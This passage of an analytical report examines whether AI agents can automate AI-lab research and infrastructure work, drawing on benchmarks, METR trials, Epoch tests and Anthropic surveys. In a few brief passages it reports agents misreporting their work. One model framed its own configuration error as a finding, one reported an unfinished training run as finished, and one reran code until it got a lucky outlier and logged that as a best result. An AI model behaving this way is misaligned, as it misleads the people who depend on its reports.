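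If, for example, five of the 20 problems were unsolvable, even a perfect agent would score only 75 per cent. An agent that solved nine of the other 15 would score 45 per cent, although its success rate on the solvable problems would be 60 per cent. A reader who didn't know about the five would blame the agent for all eleven failures. Unsolvable problems could fully explain scores as low as those of 2025 only if they made up nearly the whole test, but they do make it uncertain how poor the agents were.

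"Not solvable under test conditions" could mean that the files lacked a necessary fact, or that an agent needed to do something impossible in the test, such as rerunning a job on a large cluster. A missing fact would be an example of what Collins calls mismatched saliences. The people who prepare such a problem already know the answer and can easily leave out a fact they take for granted, so veterans are poorly placed to judge whether the test is complete. A better check is to see whether a skilled engineer from another team can find the cause from the files, or at least to list every fact the known solution relies on and look for each one in the files.

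### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested agents on tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it applies to its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. None of the tasks is infrastructure work, but planning an experiment, running a pilot and interpreting the results are also part of research at a lab.

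Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place in October, each meeting an average of 65 per cent of the marking criteria. Only 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, and by that standard all the work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. The authors warn that models may earn most of their marks on the easier criteria, so 65 per cent does not mean that two thirds of the job is automated.

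Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could be a problem for any lab that wants agents to check other agents' work.

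Hong and colleagues emphasise that real tasks, unlike most benchmarks, require models to gather context. Yet the failures they describe in detail seem to come more from a lack of ability than from missing context. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A careful newcomer who knew nothing about Epoch could have found the mistake by reading a few of the empty responses.

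In the graphic design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer with the same assignment made a simple one. The designer also had experience that the examples may not have conveyed, so the comparison does not entirely rule out a lack of tacit knowledge as the cause. But if examples are not enough, a longer style guide may not help either. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and Epoch removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

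These results come from a small organisation with precise requirements, and its staff have some reason to grade strictly because the system might replace them. Their strict standard also partly hides the value of delegation, since a draft that meets 82 per cent of the criteria can save an employee time if she can quickly find the parts that fall short.

### Faults in running systems

Several benchmarks test agents on keeping online services running, which resembles being on call during a training run. Engineers who do this work get an alert, look through telemetry (the logs, measurements and request records a system produces) and try to find the cause before more users notice.

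Microsoft's AIOpsLab (2025) sets up a working copy of an online service, such as a hotel booking site made of many small programs. It sends the service artificial traffic and then breaks something. The fault might be a wrong network port or a database that no longer accepts a program's password. Depending on the problem, the agent has to say whether there is a fault, locate it, explain its cause or repair it. For a repair, the benchmark checks whether the service works again.

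ITBench (2025), from IBM, also injects faults into live systems. OpenRCA (2025) instead uses recordings of 335 failures from three companies' systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. An agent might learn only that a failure occurred within a certain half-hour. It must then name the component where the failure began, the time, the reason, or some combination of these.

| Benchmark | How it produces faults | Best result when published, early 2025 |
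|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Injects them into a working demonstration service | 59% of problems |
| ITBench | Injects them into live systems | 13.8% of reliability incidents resolved |
| OpenRCA | Uses recorded telemetry from past failures | 11.3% of failures, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

These figures come from models several generations old, so they do not show how well agents perform in late 2026. They differ partly because the benchmarks are scored differently. AIOpsLab includes the easy question of whether there is a fault, while OpenRCA gives credit only if every requested part of the answer is correct. If an agent is right about each of three parts 70 per cent of the time, independently, it gets all three right only 34 per cent of the time. An engineer might still find the name of the faulty component useful even if the agent was wrong about the minute it failed.

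Testers who inject faults know the right answer, which is a major advantage over using everyday records. They can count the faults an agent misses and, if they leave some systems healthy, its false alarms. OpenAI's success rate for monitoring training runs does not give either count.

A freshly installed demonstration service has no operating history to learn from, such as a node that has overheated twice, a setting that silently disabled part of the code, or a filter that a colleague remembers from last year. An engineer who had worked on the service would have little advantage over a competent newcomer, so scores on these tests, high or low, are little evidence of how much system context matters. OpenRCA's systems do have a history, but the agent works mainly from telemetry and cannot probe the system, as an engineer can by replaying a run on different nodes. When an agent fails on OpenRCA,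 it may have overlooked the evidence, or the telemetry may not have contained it.

Training runs also fail differently from online services. A slow component in an online service usually shows up in its own measurements, but a slow chip in a training run is hard to find because thousands of others look equally slow. A benchmark for training infrastructure would have to include stalls, slow nodes and wrong numbers that trigger no error. Altenbernd and colleagues have shown how to inject corrupted numbers into small models, and ByteDance's incident records could be used to decide which other faults to include and how often.

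### The same task with and without the team's records

None of these tests reports results for the same task with and without the team's records, so they cannot show whether an agent failed because the task was hard or because it lacked context. Studies that compare a project's maintainers with outsiders come closer, but the two groups may differ in more than their knowledge of the project. A tester can run the same agent with and without the records and keep everything else the same, because the agent does not remember its previous attempt.

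Each task needs at least three versions. In the first, the agent has the code and the logs of the current run. In the second, it can also search the team's tickets, chat threads and incident reports. In the third, it has the code, the logs and a veteran's short note on the relevant facts about the system. The following success rates are invented to show three results that would call for different responses.

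| What the agent has | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and current logs | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The same, plus the team's records | 75% | 45% | 42% |
| The same code and logs, plus a veteran's note | 80% | 80% | 45% |

With result A, the lab should connect its agents to the records. With result B, the agent does not get the facts it needs from the records, so the tester can check whether the facts in the note appear anywhere in the files. If they do, the agent needs better search, and if they don't, the lab needs to interview its veteran staff. With result C, the agent does little better even with the relevant facts, so the lab has to wait for a more capable agent or keep the task with its staff. A test with only the first row would have given 40 per cent in all three cases.

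Skilled engineers from outside the team should attempt the same versions. If they also fail without the records but succeed with them, the task depends on context, and the agent's failure is weak evidence about its ability. If they succeed without the records, the agent probably lacks skill.

The records must stop at the moment the fault appeared, because later messages and code changes contain the answer. It is harder to keep the answer out of the veteran's note. In the invented case of the loss that jumps, a note saying that the hot node also ran hot before two earlier failures nearly identifies the cause, and an agent could repeat the suggestion without understanding anything. Veterans could instead write down what they know about each part of the cluster before anyone knows the cause. The note would then include true facts about parts that did not cause the fault, and the agent would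 have to work out which facts mattered. Some attempts should also include an equally long note about a different cluster, to test whether extra text helps or harms the agent regardless of its content.

Testers could also create the history themselves. On a small cluster, they could make one node overheat before several injected failures, switch off a piece of code with an obscure setting, and leave a discussion of both in a chat thread. They could then inject a new fault and control who sees the thread. Because the testers invented the history, no model could have learned it in training. A planted history would be simpler and tidier than a real one, so agents would probably find it easier to use.

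OpenAI's set of 41 bugs can detect only a large effect from records. Suppose OpenAI ran each bug once with records and once without, and the result changed for ten of them. If the records turned eight failures into successes and two successes into failures, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. With nine and one, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Repeated attempts at the same bugs would make each result more reliable but would not add new kinds of bug.

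OpenAI could begin by having GPT-6 Astra retry the nine bugs it did not solve. The researchers who fixed them know which facts mattered, and could put those facts in a note without revealing the cause. The agent would have to retry the bugs both with and without the note, because some failures are bad luck. If it had a 30 per cent chance of solving each bug, it would solve two or three of the nine on average on a second attempt without the note.

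## Experiments on familiarity with a codebase

A simple way to measure the value of system context is to time two people on the same task, one who knows the codebase and one who doesn't. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR did this with five recent issues (bug reports or change requests) from one of its own repositories, as a check on its main measure of AI progress. The repository's maintainers fixed the issues as part of their normal work, and outside contractors tried the same ones.

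### Maintainers and contractors on the same issues

The researchers split one issue in two, which made six tasks, and published times from both groups for four of them. Maintainers graded each fix as they would any proposed change. A grade of 1 meant they could accept it as it was, 0.75 meant it had trivial faults, and 0.25 meant it needed small changes first.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
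|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that crashed over a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Reweight the runs in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 0.25 |
| Half of a two-part issue (the contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the gap as 5 to 18 times. In total, the maintainers needed 35 minutes and the contractors almost six hours.

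Four tasks from one repository cannot establish a general ratio, and this one probably shrinks as tasks get longer. Suppose a newcomer needs 70 minutes to get oriented and then works half as fast as a maintainer. A 5-minute job would take the newcomer 80 minutes and a 20-minute job 110, close to what METR measured. But a job that takes a maintainer four hours would take the newcomer a little over nine, only 2.3 times as long. On this reading, familiarity matters most for the small repairs that fill an engineer's day. A person also has to get oriented only once, while an agent without memory has to do it again for every task, though this uses machine time rather than an engineer's.

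Some of the gap also came from general skill. The contractors were professionals with about five years' experience on average, but some did not know a data-tracking tool that the repository used or had to look up a standard statistical method. The AI models that METR tried on the same issues knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the wider codebase. An agent therefore resembles a newcomer with unusually broad general knowledge but no experience on the project.

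Familiarity made less difference to the speed of checking work than to the speed of doing it. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution, while contractors took 8 minutes, or 2.3 times as long. An outsider who delegates to an agent mainly has to brief it and check its work, so delegation could close much of the time gap between outsiders and maintainers. But the outsider's checks would be less reliable. Different maintainers' grades correlated at 88 to 91 per cent, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for contractors' grades.

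### Why an agent's time horizon is closer to a newcomer's

The main purpose of METR's paper was to define the time horizon, the measure behind the forecasts that Naam compared with lab data. METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, and t is the time a person needs for the task, usually the geometric mean of contractors' times on successful attempts. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, and an agent usually finishes a task of that length much faster than a person would.

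The value of t depends on whose time METR uses. OpenAI's o1 model had a time horizon of about 39 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80 per cent success were roughly a fifth as long as those for 50 per cent, which implies a β of about 0.86. For the comment-writing task, the formula gives o1 an 85 per cent chance of success if t is the maintainer's 5 minutes, and 32 per cent if it is the contractor's 93 minutes. The model failed all eight attempts. Across all the internal tasks, the three models METR tested did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times.

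METR also chooses tasks that people can do without knowing a project's history. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean two hours of an experienced employee's work. If the ratios from the internal issues applied, a maintainer could do such a task in about 7 to 24 minutes.

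The horizon has other limits as a guide to delegation. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a list of cautions by one of the paper's main authors. He noted that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours, and that an agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. The statistical critique *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, where many maintenance jobs probably fall.

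Agents also improved faster than METR could lengthen its tests. That month METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, to 31. By May, it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models seem to have lacked research judgement, and a longer briefing about METR's systems might not fix that.

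### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

Kwa and colleagues' comparison shows how quickly maintainers work without an agent, but not how much an agent would help them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this question with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

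The developers listed real issues they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. The 246 issues took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

Developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent.

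These tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is a historical result. The proposed causes are still useful because several concern the projects themselves and what developers know about them. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, unreliable output, the size and complexity of the projects, the developers' familiarity with them, and unwritten knowledge about them.

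Before starting, developers rated how much experience they had with each type of task. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer thought AI had saved him three hours when he was using a feature of the version-control software for the first time. Another learned from the AI about a test function in his own project that he hadn't known existed. A maintainer of a very specialised part of the code thought that no agent could do better there than he could.

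The delegation rule predicts this pattern, because people who work fast have little time to save. But the trial randomised access to AI, not familiarity, so the tasks developers knew well may have differed in other ways, such as being shorter or more finicky. The researchers call the evidence moderate and collected the ratings only for the later half of the tasks.

Developers described the unwritten requirements to the researchers. One said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and put its edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a certain line had to stay for compatibility with older data, but the model had no information about what that data looked like. He found this "very hard to give" to the model as context. He could explain the problem to an interviewer, so such knowledge is at least partly undocumented rather than tacit. He may have had difficulty because he thought of the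 old data only when he saw the model delete the line. An agent that asked before deleting code whose purpose was unclear would have avoided some of these mistakes.

### The follow-up and the tasks that developers kept out

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial had 57 developers, including ten from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that its results were no longer reliable.

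| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

For the returning developers, the estimated effect of AI changed from a slowdown to a time saving within a year, although they had presumably become more familiar with their projects. If the change is real, familiarity limited how much the tools of early 2025 helped, but not permanently. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and younger. If large, mature codebases had been the main obstacle, AI should have helped this group more, but its estimated saving was smaller. The intervals overlap too much to show whether the two groups differ.

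METR (2026) thinks these estimates probably understate the true effect. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 hours.

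Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent, and two like the one described above. If he submits only the eight, the trial records a saving of 10 per cent. Over all ten, AI would cut his time from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67 per cent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tries to allow for the missing tasks and developers and arrives at a speed-up of about 20 per cent. It deliberately uses high values to test how much selection could matter, and presents the result as such a test, not as a best guess.

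Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR listed several alternatives, including shorter, more intensive experiments, randomising by developer instead of by task, and giving everyone the same task.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design prevented participants from holding back the tasks that suited AI best, and let all of them use AI. But it also removed most of the familiarity with the code that participants in earlier trials had, since these participants had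 presumably not spent years working on the script. The result is therefore closer to how much a better model helps a newcomer than to how much it helps a maintainer.

### Whether maintainers would accept an agent's code

An agent that doesn't know a project can also write working code that its maintainers would not want. METR (2026) tested this in March with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects that uses automated tests to judge each solution. Four active maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, covering 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change.

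The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure, so an agent with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent changes that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

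Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- The change did not properly solve the problem or had bugs.
- It broke other parts of the code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

These reasons do not show whether the agent lacked context or ability. An agent that breaks other code may not have known about a dependency, or may not have looked for one. A breach of convention is easier to interpret, because a competent outsider would make the same mistake if nobody had written the convention down. The maintainers' treatment of the human changes also suggests that some of their standards vary between reviewers or over time, which would make those standards hard to record.

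The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the rates are out of date. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could have prevented many of the rejections and does not treat them as evidence of a basic limit on what agents can do.

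The issues were also small, and human solutions averaged about 17 lines. In an earlier METR study of 18 tasks and one model, the changes averaged more than 500 lines. In preliminary work on projects from the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a change right but left out documentation and tests or broke formatting rules.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests in open-source projects often check for one particular solution, because people wrote them for a change they had already discussed at length. If the issue doesn't mention a requirement from that discussion, a valid solution can fail. To check for this error, METR had maintainers review failed solutions to 27 issues. They found valid solutions for only one issue, so leniency was the bigger problem on this benchmark.

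### From open-source projects to AI labs

An AI lab's code is private, so models from other companies have probably never seen it. Popular open-source projects are likely to be in every model's training data, along with years of public discussion about them. A general-purpose agent would therefore start with less knowledge of a lab's code than it had of the code in METR's trials. A lab can overcome this by training its models on its own code or giving them access to its records. OpenAI's models evidently had enough such training or access to score near the maximum on Monorepo-Bench, which used an internal repository.

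Lab code also changes faster than a ten-year-old library does. Some of what a veteran remembers will be wrong after a few months, while an agent can read the current version every time. But the newest code is also understood by the fewest people. When ByteDance trained its mixture-of-experts model, custom changes caused a larger share of the problems than they had in the conventional run. For problems in newly changed code, the most useful knowledge may be only a few days old and held by whoever made the last change, so five years at the lab may be less of an advantage than the trials suggest.

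Engineers at AI labs also know agents better than the developers in METR's first trial, of whom only 44 per cent had used Cursor before. Lab engineers can use models before the public can, and if an agent keeps making the same mistake, a colleague may be able to correct the agent itself. These advantages should make delegation worthwhile sooner at a lab. They may also make lab staff more optimistic about their own tools, and METR's developers were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

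The maintainers' standards apply to only some of a lab's code. A researcher has little reason to care about the style of a script that will be deleted after one ablation. But an unconventional change to the shared code that every training run depends on can cause trouble for years, so a maintainer's objections are worth taking seriously. Acceptance rates from open-source libraries are therefore a better guide to agents' work on training infrastructure than to their work on experiments.

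Outsiders will find it hard to repeat these studies inside a lab. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

A lab could run the comparison itself whenever engineers change teams. It would time newcomers and veterans on the same kinds of issue, with and without an agent, and have a maintainer who doesn't know who did the work grade the results. METR's studies cover veterans with and without an agent, and newcomers without one, but not newcomers with an agent on the same issues. That missing group matters most for staffing. If an agent cut the contractors' time on the plotting bug from 81 minutes to 10, a lab could assign such repairs to almost anyone, even though the maintainer would still be twice as fast.

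## Surveys and interviews with researchers and engineers

Logs and trials show what happens after someone gives a task to an agent, so they reveal little about which tasks people keep for themselves, or why. The fullest account of those choices is *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, for which Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. The company also analysed 200,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The best models available to staff at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Newer models have long since overtaken them, so the percentages are out of date, but the reasons that people gave may still apply.

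### What Anthropic's staff handed over in 2025

Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and that it made them 50 per cent more productive, up from 20 per cent. Debugging was the most common use. Staff could name several uses, and 55 per cent used Claude daily for debugging, 42 per cent to understand existing code, and 37 per cent to build new features. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 per cent of their work. Someone with average use who could hand over the full 20 per cent would still have to supervise about two thirds of the work that involved Claude.

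These figures are approximate because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which produced them, offered answers only in bands of 20 percentage points. An engineer who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as one who could delegate a fifth of her work. If Anthropic used the middle of each band to calculate the average, the true average behind the reported 59 per cent could be anywhere from 49 to 69.

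The questionnaire also left "fully delegate" undefined. Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have counted only tasks that need no checking, and others tasks that need a quick look. This matters when comparing the survey with the index Anthropic later published. In 2025 some staff said they could fully delegate more than 20 per cent of their work, but in the index the share of research and development work led by Claude was still under 1 per cent in February 2026. That is despite the index seeming to use an easier standard, since work led by Claude can include human supervision. However, staff reported what they could delegate, while the index is an estimate of what Claude did, and staff may have included pieces of work too small to count as tasks in the index.

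About half the answers came from people who responded to a post in the company's chat channels, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. The rest came from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31 per cent replied. Respondents had to give their names and were judging their employer's main product. The session records at least support the trend staff described. Between February and August 2025, the longest series of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

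### Reasons for delegating a task

Interviewed staff gave fairly consistent reasons for delegating. Most of these reasons correspond to a quantity in the delegation rule, under which delegating saves time if b + c < p × t, where b is the time spent briefing the agent, c is the time spent checking its work, p is the agent's success rate, and t is the time the person would need to do the task alone.

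| Staff delegated tasks that were | Effect in the delegation rule |
|---|---|
| Outside their own knowledge, but simple | High t, because they would have had to learn something first, and high p |
| Easy to verify | Low c |
| Well defined or separate from the rest of the project | Low b |
| Not critical in quality, such as throwaway research code | Little damage from a failure that nobody notices |
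| Quicker to describe than to do | b well below t |
| Repetitive or boring | None, since the rule counts only minutes |

The first two reasons seem to conflict. Some engineers mainly delegated work in areas they did not know, while others preferred to delegate familiar work because they could tell whether Claude was right. Both choices can save time. Delegating unfamiliar work can save an engineer a lot of time because she does not have to learn the subject. She gains less per task from delegating familiar work, but she can check it quickly and is less likely to miss a mistake.

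What the engineer doesn't know also matters, because delegating to an agent works best where the two have different gaps in their knowledge. One employee gave Claude most of his infrastructure problems because they were not difficult and because, as he put it, "I don't know Git or Linux very well". Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and Linux, an operating system, are standard tools with vast public documentation, so he lacked general skill that Claude had. An engineer who knows her own team's code, by contrast, has system context that Claude lacks.

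They coincide when a task is unfamiliar to the engineer and depends on knowledge the agent lacks. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior might suggest. He had the experience to reject it, but someone who had delegated the task because they knew nothing about security might have accepted it.

The employee who complained of a cold start, which he called "probably the biggest blocker right now", was talking about work he knew well. He explained that he had a lot of information about how his team's codebase worked "that Claude will not have by default". He could have spent time refining the instructions, but would rather do the job himself. He did not say that Claude would fail if it had the information, or that he could not put it into words, so most of it was probably undocumented knowledge.

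Anthropic groups this remark with one from somebody who would not bother using Claude for a task of less than ten minutes. The two are related, because at a success rate of 70 per cent, delegating a ten-minute task saves time only if briefing and checking take less than seven minutes. For a four-hour task in the same codebase, with ten minutes of briefing and thirty of checking, delegation would save time at any success rate above 17 per cent. A cold start therefore mostly discourages engineers from delegating short tasks, unless so many facts are missing that the briefing takes hours. Anthropic does not count how many people gave each reason, so "biggest blocker" is one person's judgement.

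People consistently handled high-level thinking and strategy themselves, as well as design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. They expected this to change. Planning and design already made up 9.9 per cent of Claude Code use in August 2025, up from 1 per cent in February. Claude also answered many questions that people had once asked colleagues, and some regretted having fewer chances for mentoring. One employee said Claude had cut his reliance on his team by 80 per cent, but that the remaining 20 per cent was crucial and he still took it to colleagues. OpenAI's support teams may likewise have been left with the hardest questions.

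### Later surveys at Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The company reported that none thought so. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five had at first given a higher answer than "unlikely". When Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, four agreed that the chance was below 50 per cent, and the fifth never answered the question directly.

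METR objected that the most sceptical answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered everything from impossible to nearly even odds. It also objected that staff could see from the form that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and that one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It added that following up only the high answers could have lowered the total, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but based this on other evidence.

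Employees do not always have a reason to praise their own company's product. High answers in the 2025 study made Claude look useful, but low answers in the survey on Opus 4.6 supported the company's case that the model was safe.

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and did not follow up on their answers. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. About the same proportion had given high answers for Opus 4.6 before Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would have lowered the numbers this time too. The two surveys were too small to show whether staff thought the newer model was closer to replacing anyone.

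The weaknesses that staff listed are more useful here than the votes. They said the model was worse than an entry-level colleague at managing week-long ambiguous tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, taste, verification, following instructions, and judging what to believe. Of these, only understanding priorities clearly depends on knowing the organisation. The comparison may hide other gaps of that kind, because a new recruit also starts without knowing the lab's systems, though he learns them over the following months.

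Anthropic illustrated these weaknesses with incidents from daily work. In one long session, the model wrote a tutorial on adapting GPU optimisations to another type of chip. It had read the relevant code but had not checked which method the company used in production, so the tutorial's main argument was irrelevant. Later it reported that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the target number of tokens for the number processed. The loss was also too high for a finished run, which the user noticed. Missing system context may explain the first error, but not the second, which the model found as soon as it reread the figures it had failed to check. In another incident, it reran identical code to try to get a faster time by chance, and recorded an outlier as a new best result.

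Anthropic chose these examples to show the model's limits, and some came from unfinished versions of it. As of September 2026, the company still concluded that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy and it saw early signs that research might be accelerating. One senior official had made the equivalent judgement about Mythos Preview after talking to employees and observing their work. That judgement concerned whole jobs, so it is compatible with agents doing most of the work on some tasks.

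### Faster work and more valuable work

Even accurate reports of time saved can exaggerate what a lab gains. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that 27 per cent of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This work included experiments that would have cost too much to do by hand, as well as dashboards and other conveniences. An engineer who builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but the dashboard may be something she would not previously have spent even an hour on. According to the website The State of AI, Anthropic measured an eightfold rise in the daily amount of code that a typical engineer there merged, comparing 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. The company called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

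In a larger survey between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly academics, software engineers and researchers, about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. With one wording, the median estimate of the value multiple was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027.

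METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew of the trial in which developers wrongly believed that AI had saved them time, which may have made their estimates more realistic or pushed them too low. Their work may also have been different. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the medians may not hold for technical workers in general.

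METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers before individual contributors. In research engineering, managers may be able to see whether a project finished sooner, but they are less likely to know which facts an engineer had to explain to the agent. A survey about system context would therefore still need to include engineers.

### Autonomy task by task

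*ZGCM-1* (Jiyan He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the team at two research institutes in Beijing that trained ZGCM-1, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. After the training, nine core contributors each rated the autonomy of AI agents in 11 types of task on a five-level scale. Ratings for each type of task can show which tasks agents do well, which broad questions about "your work" cannot. At level 1, people do the work and AI helps with single steps. At level 2, AI carries out a procedure that people have specified. At level 3, it adapts routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At level 4, it plans, acts and corrects itself towards a goal that people have set. At level 5, it would also choose the research goals.

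The means in this table are calculated from the individual ratings.

| Task | Mean rating | Lowest and highest | Level agreed by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | 4.0 | 3–5 | 4 |
| Deployment engineering | 3.8 | 2–4 | 4 |
| Operator design (code for single calculations on a chip) | 3.7 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Managing the computing platform | 3.6 | 2–4 | 3 |
| Model evaluation | 3.6 | 1–4 | 3 |
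| Data acquisition | 3.2 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Synthetic data generation | 3.1 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Data cleaning | 2.6 | 2–3 | 3 |
| Training and inference framework design | 2.6 | 2–3 | 3 |
| Learning algorithm design | 2.0 | 1–3 | 2 |
| Model architecture design | 1.9 | 1–3 | 2 |

The levels are ranks, so small differences between the means aren't meaningful. The raters also applied the levels differently. One rater averaged 3.7 across all tasks and another 2.2, although both had worked on the same project with the same tools. For model evaluation, seven raters chose level 4 and one chose level 1. But all nine rated experimentation and monitoring above both architecture design and algorithm design, so that difference doesn't depend on how strict each rater was.

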